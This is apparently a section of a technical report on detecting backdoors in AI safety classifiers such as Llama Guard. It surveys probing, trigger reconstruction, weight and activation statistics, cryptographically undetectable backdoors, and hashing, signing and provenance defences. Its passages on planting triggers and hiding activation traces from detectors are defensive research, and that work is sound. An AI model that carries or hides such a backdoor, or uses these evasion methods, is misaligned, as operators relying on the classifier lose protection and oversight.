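Lelle then ran the test on 34 adapters for the smaller Qwen model. Four were clean, and 30 were trained on data containing 15 to 24 poisoned examples. For each statistic, Lelle set the threshold just high enough to flag none of the clean adapters, then counted how many of the poisoned ones it flagged. The AUC in the table measures how well the scores separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

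| Probes used | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean | AUC (gap; mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1.000; 1.000 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1.000; 1.000 |
| 15, without any phrase sharing its rare token | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 0.908; 0.925 |

Leaving out the trigger made no difference as long as related phrases remained. When Lelle removed those too, every adapter the test missed had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and at those counts the backdoor itself often failed. The test still caught all 15 adapters trained on 20 or more, which is more encouraging than the overall rate of 83% to 87%.

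But the last row probably overstates how well the method works. Five of the 15 remaining probes had the same general form as the trigger, and phrases of that form had already set off the stronger backdoors about 20% of the time. A defender who didn't know what the trigger looked like might not include them. With Lelle's longer trigger, whose backdoor hardly responded to other phrases, the gap failed completely when no probe overlapped the trigger.

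Lelle applied the thresholds from the smaller Qwen model to the 7-billion-parameter version and to Llama 3.2 without adjusting them, and they still worked well. The Llama model had learned a different cue from the same trigger, so a good set of probes has to cover several possible cues.

Operators could adapt the method to find the opposite attack, which blocks harmless text of a chosen kind. They would collect harmless questions on many subjects, companies and file formats, then look for a group with far more false alarms than the others. Lelle didn't test this, and it would find only the targets the operators thought to include.

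### What four clean adapters can show

The absence of false alarms in Lelle's test is weak evidence because there were only four clean adapters. If the detector's true false alarm rate is p, the chance that four clean adapters all pass is (1 − p)⁴. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.527

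A detector that wrongly flagged up to about 53% of clean adapters could therefore have produced the same result.

Lelle also chose the thresholds after seeing the scores, which guaranteed that none of the four clean adapters would raise an alarm. The 53% limit still holds, but zero is no longer a fair best guess for the false-alarm rate. The threshold is the highest of the four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it would have a one in five chance of scoring above the threshold. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and that more clean adapters could raise the thresholds and reduce the number of backdoors caught.

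The margins were narrow too. With the 15 non-overlapping probes, the largest gap for a clean adapter was 2.8 points, about what two changed verdicts in 60 would produce. To show at 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, a researcher would have to test 299 clean adapters without a single alarm.

### Trying the vocabulary one token at a time

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a larger version of probing on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, built from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For one of the benchmark's four kinds of attack, they fine-tuned the models to label requests safe or unsafe and planted a trigger that made them label harmful requests safe. These models do the same job as guard models, but none was built from an existing guard model.

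The researchers added each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack they tested, and in the top three in 17.

However, they had put the trigger into the pool of candidates themselves. The result shows that the ranking can often recognise a trigger that is in the pool, which is easier than finding one. The difference hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because an operator could try a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts in about four hours at the speed assumed earlier. A pool of single tokens would not contain a longer trigger, so the search could succeed only if one of the trigger's tokens worked alone.

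The safety classifiers built on Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) labelled 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe when the trigger was present, and no token had a comparable effect on the clean versions. In the classifier built on OLMo 3 (7 billion), 22 other tokens worked better than the trigger. In the one built on Qwen 3 (4 billion), 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's rank was uninformative. That classifier may have learned to respond to almost any extra token in the right place.

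An operator who saw the Qwen result would know not to deploy the model, even without knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about all their models, arguing that it is suspicious in itself when a great many strings get past a model's safeguards. The comparison with a clean model matters because clean classifiers have weaknesses too.

A backdoor tied to a concept can also respond to related terms that the attacker didn't choose. In Llama 3.1, a backdoor trained on various names for one politician also responded to the names of two other politicians, up to 97% of the time. A search that tries the names of many famous people could therefore find the backdoor without including the name the attacker chose, though it wouldn't show which name that was.

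The method requires the operator to know what the attacker wants the model to do. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a separate post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that this is unavoidable. An ordinary chat model already has countless rules that work like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt starts with a request for Spanish. Only the attacker's intention makes one of them malicious, so a search for every hidden rule would produce an overwhelming number of false positives. Guard models are an easier case than chat models when the attacker wants to let harmful text through, because the verdict must then be "safe". If the attacker wants to block a particular subject, the operator has much more to guess.

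### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of guessing phrases, a tester can use the model itself to search for the trigger. One method starts with a random string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the unwanted output more likely. It tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues used several versions of this search on their backdoored models, and it never recovered a planted trigger. It found generic jailbreak strings instead, which isn't surprising because the search stops at any string that produces the unwanted output, and large models have many such strings.

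Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented the work on 4 February as the basis for a practical scanner. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and let it continue the text. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Fine-tuned models often reproduce pieces of their training data this way, and in Microsoft's tests they reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
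2. Look for strings that recur across the outputs. These become the candidates.
3. Add each candidate to a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model's internal behaviour, and keep the best ten.
4. Add those ten to other prompts and check whether any of them drastically changes the output.

Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, the score in step 3 for a candidate x is

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

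The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the parts of the score. A measures attention to the candidate, which is how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. H is the randomness of the output. D measures how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate is present. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes less likely. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

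Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and it found 36 (88%). It missed the other five when step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but by the earlier calculation its false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

Another six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five of them. For one of the five, it reconstructed a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This counts as a success because an operator deciding whether to trust a model doesn't need the exact trigger.

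The scanner would need changes to work on Llama Guard. Giving the same answer to every question is odd for a chat model, but "safe" is a guard model's most common answer. A trigger that produces a "safe" verdict would not change the result for harmless prompts, so steps 3 and 4 would have to use harmful ones. A guard model may also leak less in step 1 if its developer trained it only to predict verdicts, not to reproduce prompts. Step 1 is impossible with Prompt Guard because it generates no text. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that older reconstruction methods, which struggle with the huge range of LLM outputs, may work better on classifiers with few possible outputs.

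The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's own account, the scanner works best on backdoors with a predictable output and won't find every kind. According to the research paper, which mostly covers fixed phrases, an attacker could use extra training to defeat the search for partial triggers.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to produce their own triggers. The model receives a harmful request without the trigger, along with an explanation of what a backdoor is, and proposes a trigger. Software adds the proposal to a sample of ten harmful requests and checks how many the model then answers. Proposals earn a higher reward if they work on more requests or are shorter, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce such proposals more often.

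A simpler method, fine-tuning on reversed examples with the answer first and the prompt second, had failed. In the two models tested, the best guesses out of 200 scored only 0.02 and 0.04 for overlap with the real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With reinforcement learning, correct triggers appeared suddenly after a short period of training. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter based on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6%. The method again assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor does. It also needs a model that can reason in writing about its own behaviour, which rules out Prompt Guard and might not suit Llama Guard.

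Triggers that are concepts are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers by adjusting a model's internal activations until it produced the backdoored behaviour, then working out which concept the adjustment represented. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. That failure matters for guard models because the attacks on Llama Guard 4 used themes and styles as triggers.

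### Traces in the weights

Inspecting the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the operator never runs the model. Lelle's second detector measures the size of the change an adapter makes to each weight matrix, corrects for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much these sizes vary across matrices. On the smaller Qwen model, backdoors enlarged the changes in some parts of the network more than others, so poisoned adapters showed more variation.

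| Base model | Adapters compared | AUC of this statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 in total | 0.56 |

On the smaller Qwen model, the statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the 15 non-overlapping probes had missed, so the two methods seemed complementary. On the larger model, it was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.65. Pairing each of the four clean adapters with each of the 19 poisoned ones gives 76 pairs, and the poisoned adapter had the higher score in about 49 of them, compared with 38 expected from guessing. The random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poison did. Lelle tried related statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUC above 0.70.

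On the Llama adapters, the average size of the changes separated poisoned from clean perfectly, although their variation had not. This could be due to chance. The paper's counts suggest there were three adapters of each kind. If so, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle tried several statistics, which makes it more likely that at least one would do so by chance.

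A perfect AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, either. On the smaller Qwen model, the statistic ranked every poisoned adapter above every clean one at each of the three adapter sizes Lelle tested. But the threshold for the middle size caught none of the poisoned adapters at half that size and flagged every clean one at twice that size. An operator can correct for adapter size because it is in the adapter's configuration file, but nobody has an equivalent correction for a different base model.

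Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used more statistics and many more adapters. An adapter's change to a weight matrix, BA in the earlier notation, acts with different strength in different directions. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ measure those strengths. One of the study's statistics is the share that belongs to the strongest direction:

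E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

For example, hypothetical singular values of 4, 3 and 3 give an E of 0.4, while 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8. The researchers expected a backdoor to raise E, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response might need only one strong direction, whereas a broad skill uses many. They calculated five such statistics for each of four matrices in one layer of the model, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these numbers to predict whether an adapter was poisoned.

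They did this separately for Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, in versions with 2 or 3 billion parameters. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. Combining the statistics was important because individually they had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.98, and the best one differed between models.

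This is much better evidence than four clean adapters, but the test conditions favoured the detectors. The test used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training set, so it shows that the detectors recognise attacks like those they were trained on. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't try to avoid the detector. According to the paper's abstract, the test adapters cover code and classification tasks, but the paper's list of test data includes only instructions, mathematics and question answering. None of the adapters was for a guard model.

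The researchers propose the method for screening whole model-sharing sites, where even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alerts. Each detector raised no alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Suppose a site has 10,000 adapters, ten of which have backdoors. A detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest would produce about 590 alerts, of which fewer than 2% would be real. False alarms matter much less to an operator choosing between three adapters, because rejecting a clean one does little harm.

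*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a related method for any model fine-tuned from a public base. The method compares the fine-tuned weights with the base weights to find what fine-tuning added, without needing the training data, and then monitors the model for those behaviours.

All these weight-based methods examine what an adapter or fine-tune changed. If the backdoor is already in the parent, as in the inheritance cases above, the difference between parent and derivative won't contain it. Scanning the parent may not help either. Help Net Security reports that two established tools rated all six poisoned BadBone image models as clean. The backdoors in those models appear only after customisation.

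### Traces in the activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Hughes and colleagues used them to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings, which look alike if the operator only counts how often each one works. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x its input. The researchers measured

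M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. They summarised M by its largest singular value, σ₁(M), and compared this value with and without each candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(M with c) / σ₁(M without c)

Planted triggers mostly produced a low ratio, as if the model were bypassing its refusal mechanism, while jailbreak strings mostly didn't. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The researchers report in their post that a search using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the choice may partly reflect these particular models. An operator of a guard model would also need to replace the refusal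 signal with one for the verdict "unsafe".

Attackers can try to hide such traces. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activations and outputs on ordinary text close to those of a clean model. This worked for backdoors that made answers negative, which succeeded about 68% of the time if the failed runs on the largest model are left out, so some backdoors can evidently be hidden from an activation detector. It mostly failed for backdoors that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, where attack success averaged 9%, compared with 39% without the disguise. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra training ruined general performance. The team didn't report this test for its safety classifiers.

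An operator who finds a trace of a backdoor may still be unable to use it to disable the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored behaviour from activations, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

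The experiment measured control, not detection, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier result. A direction can reveal that a backdoor is active without causing the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so an operator who tried steering would need to check the model on its real task.

### Which of these methods have researchers tried on safety classifiers?

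| Study | What the models did | Main result | Tested on safety classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, probes | Labelled prompts as injections or benign | All 30 poisoned adapters caught with overlapping probes, 25 or 26 without | Yes |
| Lelle, weights | The same | AUC of 1.000 on one model, 0.65 on a larger one | Yes |
| Hughes and colleagues | Chatted, or labelled requests safe or unsafe | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, with the trigger among the candidates | Yes, for one of four attacks |
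| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Generated text or code | 41 of 47 backdoored models caught | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Generated text or code | 95.6% average accuracy in detecting triggered inputs | No |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Followed instructions, answered questions and solved problems | All 100 test adapters correct for each base model | No |
| Harabor and colleagues | Generated text | Detection-based steering no better than random | No |

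None of these studies tested a backdoored version of Llama Guard or Prompt Guard, and even the classifiers in the first three rows came from general-purpose models. For an operator of either, probing has the best support, because it only requires running the classifier, and the probing thresholds transferred between models. A positive result would be good reason to reject a model, but after a negative result the model could still have a backdoor that doesn't respond to the phrases the operator tried.

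### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls how a model is made can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

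Their first result covers a tester who can run the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier f and adds a signature check. The new classifier f* treats one part of the input as a message m and another part as a signature s:

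f*(x) = the attacker's answer, if s is a valid signature for m

f*(x) = f(x), otherwise

If secure signatures exist, no feasible number of probes will find an input on which f* and f disagree, because finding one requires forging a signature. An operator who discovers one attack in the logs can't build a general test or filter from it, the way they could with a fixed trigger phrase, because its signature is valid only for that message.

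This result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is invisible in the weights, where the signature check might stand out. The second result covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only for simple kinds of model. The main one uses random Fourier features. The developer draws a large set of random numbers that define the model's features, leaves them fixed, and trains only each feature's weight. The attacker follows the same training procedure but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can change the verdict on an input by altering it slightly. Telling these numbers from normally drawn ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard. The paper gives a similar construction for a small neural network with one hidden layer,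 under a different assumption.

These theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. Lelle's 30 poisoned adapters and Microsoft's 41 successes show that others can be detected. In ordinary data poisoning, training determines how the model represents the trigger, and the result tends to be imprecise. The detectors depend on this imprecision, which can make the backdoor respond to related phrases, leak the trigger in the model's output or leave a pattern in the weights.

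Goldwasser and colleagues also assume a different attacker, one who writes the model's computation or chooses its random numbers. A dishonest developer or anyone who publishes a modified model could do this, but someone who slips a few dozen examples into a public dataset could not. However, the proof for testers who can read the weights covers models with fixed random features, and Llama Guard is a transformer with many trained layers. The paper neither proves that an equally well-hidden backdoor is possible there nor rules one out.

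The theorems also apply only to a tester who has to judge the finished model. They don't rule out an operator comparing a downloaded file with the one its developer released, or training a replacement on trusted data.

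## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records guarantee?

Hashes and signatures can show that a guard model is the one its developer released. Provenance records list what the developer claims to have made it from. None of them can show that the training data was free of poison, but a hash can expose a substituted file even when no test on ordinary text would.

### Matching a file to its hash

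A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing just one of Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights gives a completely different one. An operator who knows the right hash can therefore confirm that a download is an exact copy without understanding anything in it.

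To pass this check, a tampered file must have the same hash as the original. Each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An attacker who made 10¹⁸ attempts a second for ten billion years would have about a 3 in 10⁴² chance of success.

A dishonest publisher has an easier task because it can choose both files and only needs their hashes to match. It could then show reviewers a clean model and send customers a backdoored one. With SHA-256, finding a matching pair would still take about 10 trillion years at the same speed, but researchers have long been able to produce them for MD5, an older function. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) therefore advises developers to state which hash function they used, and to choose one that an authority such as the US standards agency NIST has approved.

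The expected hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. A hash copied from the page of the fake Privacy Filter model, described earlier, would have matched the malicious files.

### Asking for a version instead of a name

Software that requests a Hugging Face model by account and model name normally gets the latest version. Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means adding the identifier of one exact version to the request. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, in which each saved version is called a commit. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents and history.

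Pinning would have helped in two of the cases described earlier. If an attacker re-registers an abandoned account name, the new repository won't contain the pinned commit, so the download should fail instead of delivering the attacker's model. When Düzgün's attacker changed the templates of models that had been online for days, an operator who had pinned an earlier commit would have kept the earlier template.

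A publisher can move a label such as "latest" to a different file, so using the label doesn't pin an adapter to a fixed version. In September 2026 guidance on adapters, Red Hat recommends identifying each one by its hash and storing it in a private registry. If a server fetches the adapter from a public site whenever it starts, a change on that site can go live without anyone at the company deciding to deploy it. The base model needs to be pinned separately, because an adapter's configuration file usually identifies the base by name.

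Pinning also preserves any backdoor that was there on the first day, and it stops the developer's fixes from arriving automatically.

### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. To sign a model, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

Verify(public key, H(file), signature) = true or false

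A signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signer had the private key. Once an operator has the right public key, they can use it to check every later release and don't need a safe way to receive each new hash.

Anyone can create a key and sign a file. If the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter had signed it, the signature would have been valid, so an operator has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. Even a valid signature from an accepted publisher doesn't show that the file is the right version. An attacker who controlled a download server could supply the first Prompt Guard in place of the second, with the publisher's genuine signature. Checking the file against the hash of the intended version prevents this.

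A guard model consists of several files, and an attacker may need to change only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing them together, from a foundation for open-source software security. A manifest lists the hash of every file, and one signature covers the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model.

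Publishers can sign with keys they already manage or use Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that login. It also records the signing in a public log. Someone who stole a publisher's login could still sign a backdoored model, but the signature would appear in the log, where the publisher could notice it if they were watching. When checking a signature, the operator also has to specify the right publisher. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* checks the signature against both an expected identity and the identity provider that confirmed it.

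### Who signs models?

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The page's example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The badge shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta signed the original or that NVIDIA examined Meta's training data.

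NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from its own services. An attacker who controlled all three downloads could replace them together. An operator who compared the certificate with a copy saved earlier or obtained through another channel would notice the change.

Google has tested signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. Users could then tell whether a model came from Meta's account or an impostor's. But because Kaggle does the signing, users have to trust Kaggle as well as the uploader, and someone who takes over the uploader's account can also get valid signatures.

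Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual commits but doesn't require it. Red Hat claims in its guidance that nobody signs a safetensors file before deploying it. NVIDIA's catalogue shows that this is an exaggeration, but it is probably close to the truth for adapters from individuals. The signing software is also young. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, was still labelled "Alpha". An operator who finds no signature can record the hashes of a copy from the developer's own account to detect any later change, though this won't prove that the first download was genuine.

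### One guard model from release to deployment

Suppose the bank from the earlier example downloads Llama Guard 4 from Meta, trains an adapter to recognise fraud and sets its own threshold. Its application blocks a text x when

P(W + BA, tok(T(x))) > τ

Here T is the template, tok is the tokenizer, and W + BA is Meta's weights plus the adapter's change. P is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe", and τ is the threshold. The configuration specifies how the software assembles the model, and the bank's wrapper code runs the calculation and acts on the result. A change to any of these parts can change the verdict.

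| Part | What a harmful change could do | Who can supply the expected hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Add a backdoor | Meta |
| Adapter | Add a backdoor | The bank's training team |
| Tokenizer | Split text so that the model misses an attack | Meta |
| Configuration | Load the model with the wrong settings or labels | Meta, or the bank if it edits the file |
| Policy template | Leave out a hazard when the trigger is present | Meta, or the bank if it edits the template |
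| Threshold | Let through texts that the model considers unsafe | The bank |
| Wrapper code | Ignore the verdict, or allow the text if the model crashes | The bank and its software suppliers |

A signature from Meta could cover at most four of these seven parts. For example, the toy classifier assigns the harmful text a 98.2% probability of being unsafe. If somebody raises the threshold from 50% to 99%, the text gets through even though every file from Meta still matches its hash.

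The bank therefore needs its own manifest. When it downloads the model, it pins the commit, checks the hashes and saves a copy. After training and testing the adapter, it lists the hash of each of the seven parts, and a responsible employee signs the list. The server recomputes the hashes each time it loads the model and does not start if any differ. At a gigabyte a second, hashing Llama Guard 4's 24 gigabytes of weights takes 24 seconds. If the guard model read a written policy with each request, the bank would also need to check that text each time.

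Checking only at download would miss a later change in the bank's storage. Checking at every start would still miss an intruder who alters the running program, or an employee who can both change the threshold and sign a new list. The bank can reduce the risk from such an employee by requiring two people to approve each change.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Now suppose an attacker poisons 32 of a guard model's 33,000 training examples, as in one of the experiments by Bowers and colleagues, and the developer doesn't know. Training produces backdoored weights, which the developer hashes, signs and publishes. The operator downloads the file, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. Both checks pass because the backdoor was already in the file when the developer signed it, and no clean version ever existed.

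A signature proves only that the operator has the file the developer signed. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard, describes the problem as proving slightly more, that a deployed model is exactly what its creator intended. In this example, the signed file contains a backdoor that the developer never intended to publish.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the company SolarWinds added a backdoor to one of its products before the company signed it. Thousands of customers then installed the backdoored update, which had a valid signature.

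The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes attackers who poison training data, fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data, or alter weights during transfer or storage. Comparing a file with the developer's hash detects altered weights and poisoned fine-tunes passed off as the original. It does not detect poison in the developer's own data or in a fine-tune that its publisher openly offers as a new model. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so the signature would also cover anything an insider had changed during those steps.

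A signature stays valid after someone discovers a backdoor in the signed classifier, because the file still matches the signature. The operator has to learn about the backdoor in some other way.

### Connecting a derivative to its parent

Fine-tuning, merging and quantising all produce a new file with a new hash. Even if Meta had signed the parent, that signature would fail on the derivative, and the failure couldn't distinguish a careful fine-tune from a malicious one. Someone has to sign a separate record that connects the two files. For the bank's adapter, it might contain:

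- the hash of Llama Guard 4
- the hashes of the fraud dataset and the training code
- the hash of the finished adapter
- the bank's signature over the whole record

Red Hat recommends a similar record of who trained an adapter, from which base model and on what data. The signature shows that the bank made these claims, but they could still be false.

How fully a recipient can check a provenance record depends on the type of derivative. If the adapter is still a separate file, the recipient can compare the parent's hash with Meta's. If the bank has merged the adapter into the weights, a recipient who has the original parent and adapter can compute W + BA and compare the result with the merged model. A recipient can check a quantised copy by quantising the parent with the same software and settings, then comparing the two. These checks take much less computation than training, but rounding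 differences between software versions can prevent an exact match.

The recipient of a full fine-tune would have to repeat the training to check its provenance record. Even a true record only shows that the derivative came from its stated parent. If that parent has a backdoor, the record doesn't show whether the backdoor survived in the derivative.

### Ingredient lists for software and AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in other countries updated their recommendations for what an SBOM should contain. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds the hash of each component and a signature by the SBOM's author. It also recommends that the author state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

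CISA's document adds no fields for AI. It also allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, so an SBOM could meet the recommendations and still omit the threshold. According to CISA, the author's signature assures recipients that the SBOM is unchanged since its author created it. The recommendations leave open whether the SBOM is accurate and complete.

The G7 group's guidance from May 2026 covers AI systems in more detail. It recommends recording the model's training methods, any earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from, and a hash for the model and for each dataset. The dataset entry should also describe where the data came from and how they were collected, filtered and labelled. The guidance is voluntary, and the group says that a list of this information isn't enough by itself to improve security.

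The guidance mentions the parent model as part of a general description and doesn't specifically ask for the parent's hash there. A developer could follow it by writing "fine-tuned from Llama Guard 4", but that doesn't show which copy they used. A guard model's record should include the parent's hash.

These lists are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. In the family tree from the earlier section, Company A and Company B both trained on dataset D. If researchers found poison in D, each company could search its records and learn that its classifier needed checking. Without records, they might not remember using D. But the search could fail if it relied on hashes alone, because removing a single row from a dataset changes its hash. Names, sources and version histories would still help to find nearly identical copies.

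### Official advice on provenance

*AI Data Security*, which US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI training data. According to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the recommendations include keeping a signed database of where data came from and checking hashes whenever the data is stored or moved. Hashes can reveal later tampering with a clean dataset, but they can't show that it was clean when the developer first hashed it.

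Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), revised its supply-chain guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance lists hidden backdoors as a risk and recommends a registry of verified model versions, integrity checks, trusted sources, and initial and periodic performance tests. As the previous section explained, performance tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

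### Evidence about the training itself

A hash of a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. The developer could publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on another. Let D be the training data, C the code and settings, and s the random numbers used in training. The developer's claim is then

W = Train(D, C, s)

Several kinds of evidence could support it. One is a signed statement of how the model was built, sometimes called a training or build attestation, which records D, C and the process that produced W. Readers still have to trust whoever made the statement. A developer who posts as ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes such an attestation from a signature on the model and from a bill of materials, and notes that all three can use the same signed format. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources to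 the signing standard, and Google (2025) describes extending signatures to datasets as a future goal.

**Reproducible training** would let others check the claim by running C on D with the same random numbers and comparing the hash of the result with H(W). A match would show that nobody had edited the weights afterwards or secretly added training data.

An exact match is hard to get because computers round as they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs often split long sums among many processors and combine the parts in a varying order. The resulting small differences grow over thousands of training steps, and one different bit in the final weights changes the hash completely. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the checker may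 also need the same hardware and software. If the checker accepts weights that are close but not identical, an attacker may be able to hide a change within the allowed difference.

Many operators can afford to reproduce a small adapter. Outsiders can't reproduce Llama Guard 4 or Prompt Guard 2, because Meta hasn't published the complete training data.

**Attested hardware** could provide similar evidence without anyone repeating the training or publishing the data. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, hash what they load, and sign a statement with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A statement containing H(D), H(C) and H(W) would show that this code, running on this data, produced these weights. Operators would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and someone would have to check that C hashes all the data it uses.

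This would be more useful combined with an audit. An auditor could examine the private dataset and publish its hash, and the hardware's statement would then show that the developer trained on the audited data. But the auditor would still have to find the poison, and a small random sample would probably miss it. In the attack by Huang and colleagues on Llama Guard 4, even checking every label would have revealed nothing wrong.

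Repeating the training on poisoned data produces the same backdoor, and protected hardware processes poisoned data like any other data. The random numbers used in training also need checking. In one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier, the attacker hides the pattern in these numbers, so a checker who reuses them will reproduce the backdoor exactly.

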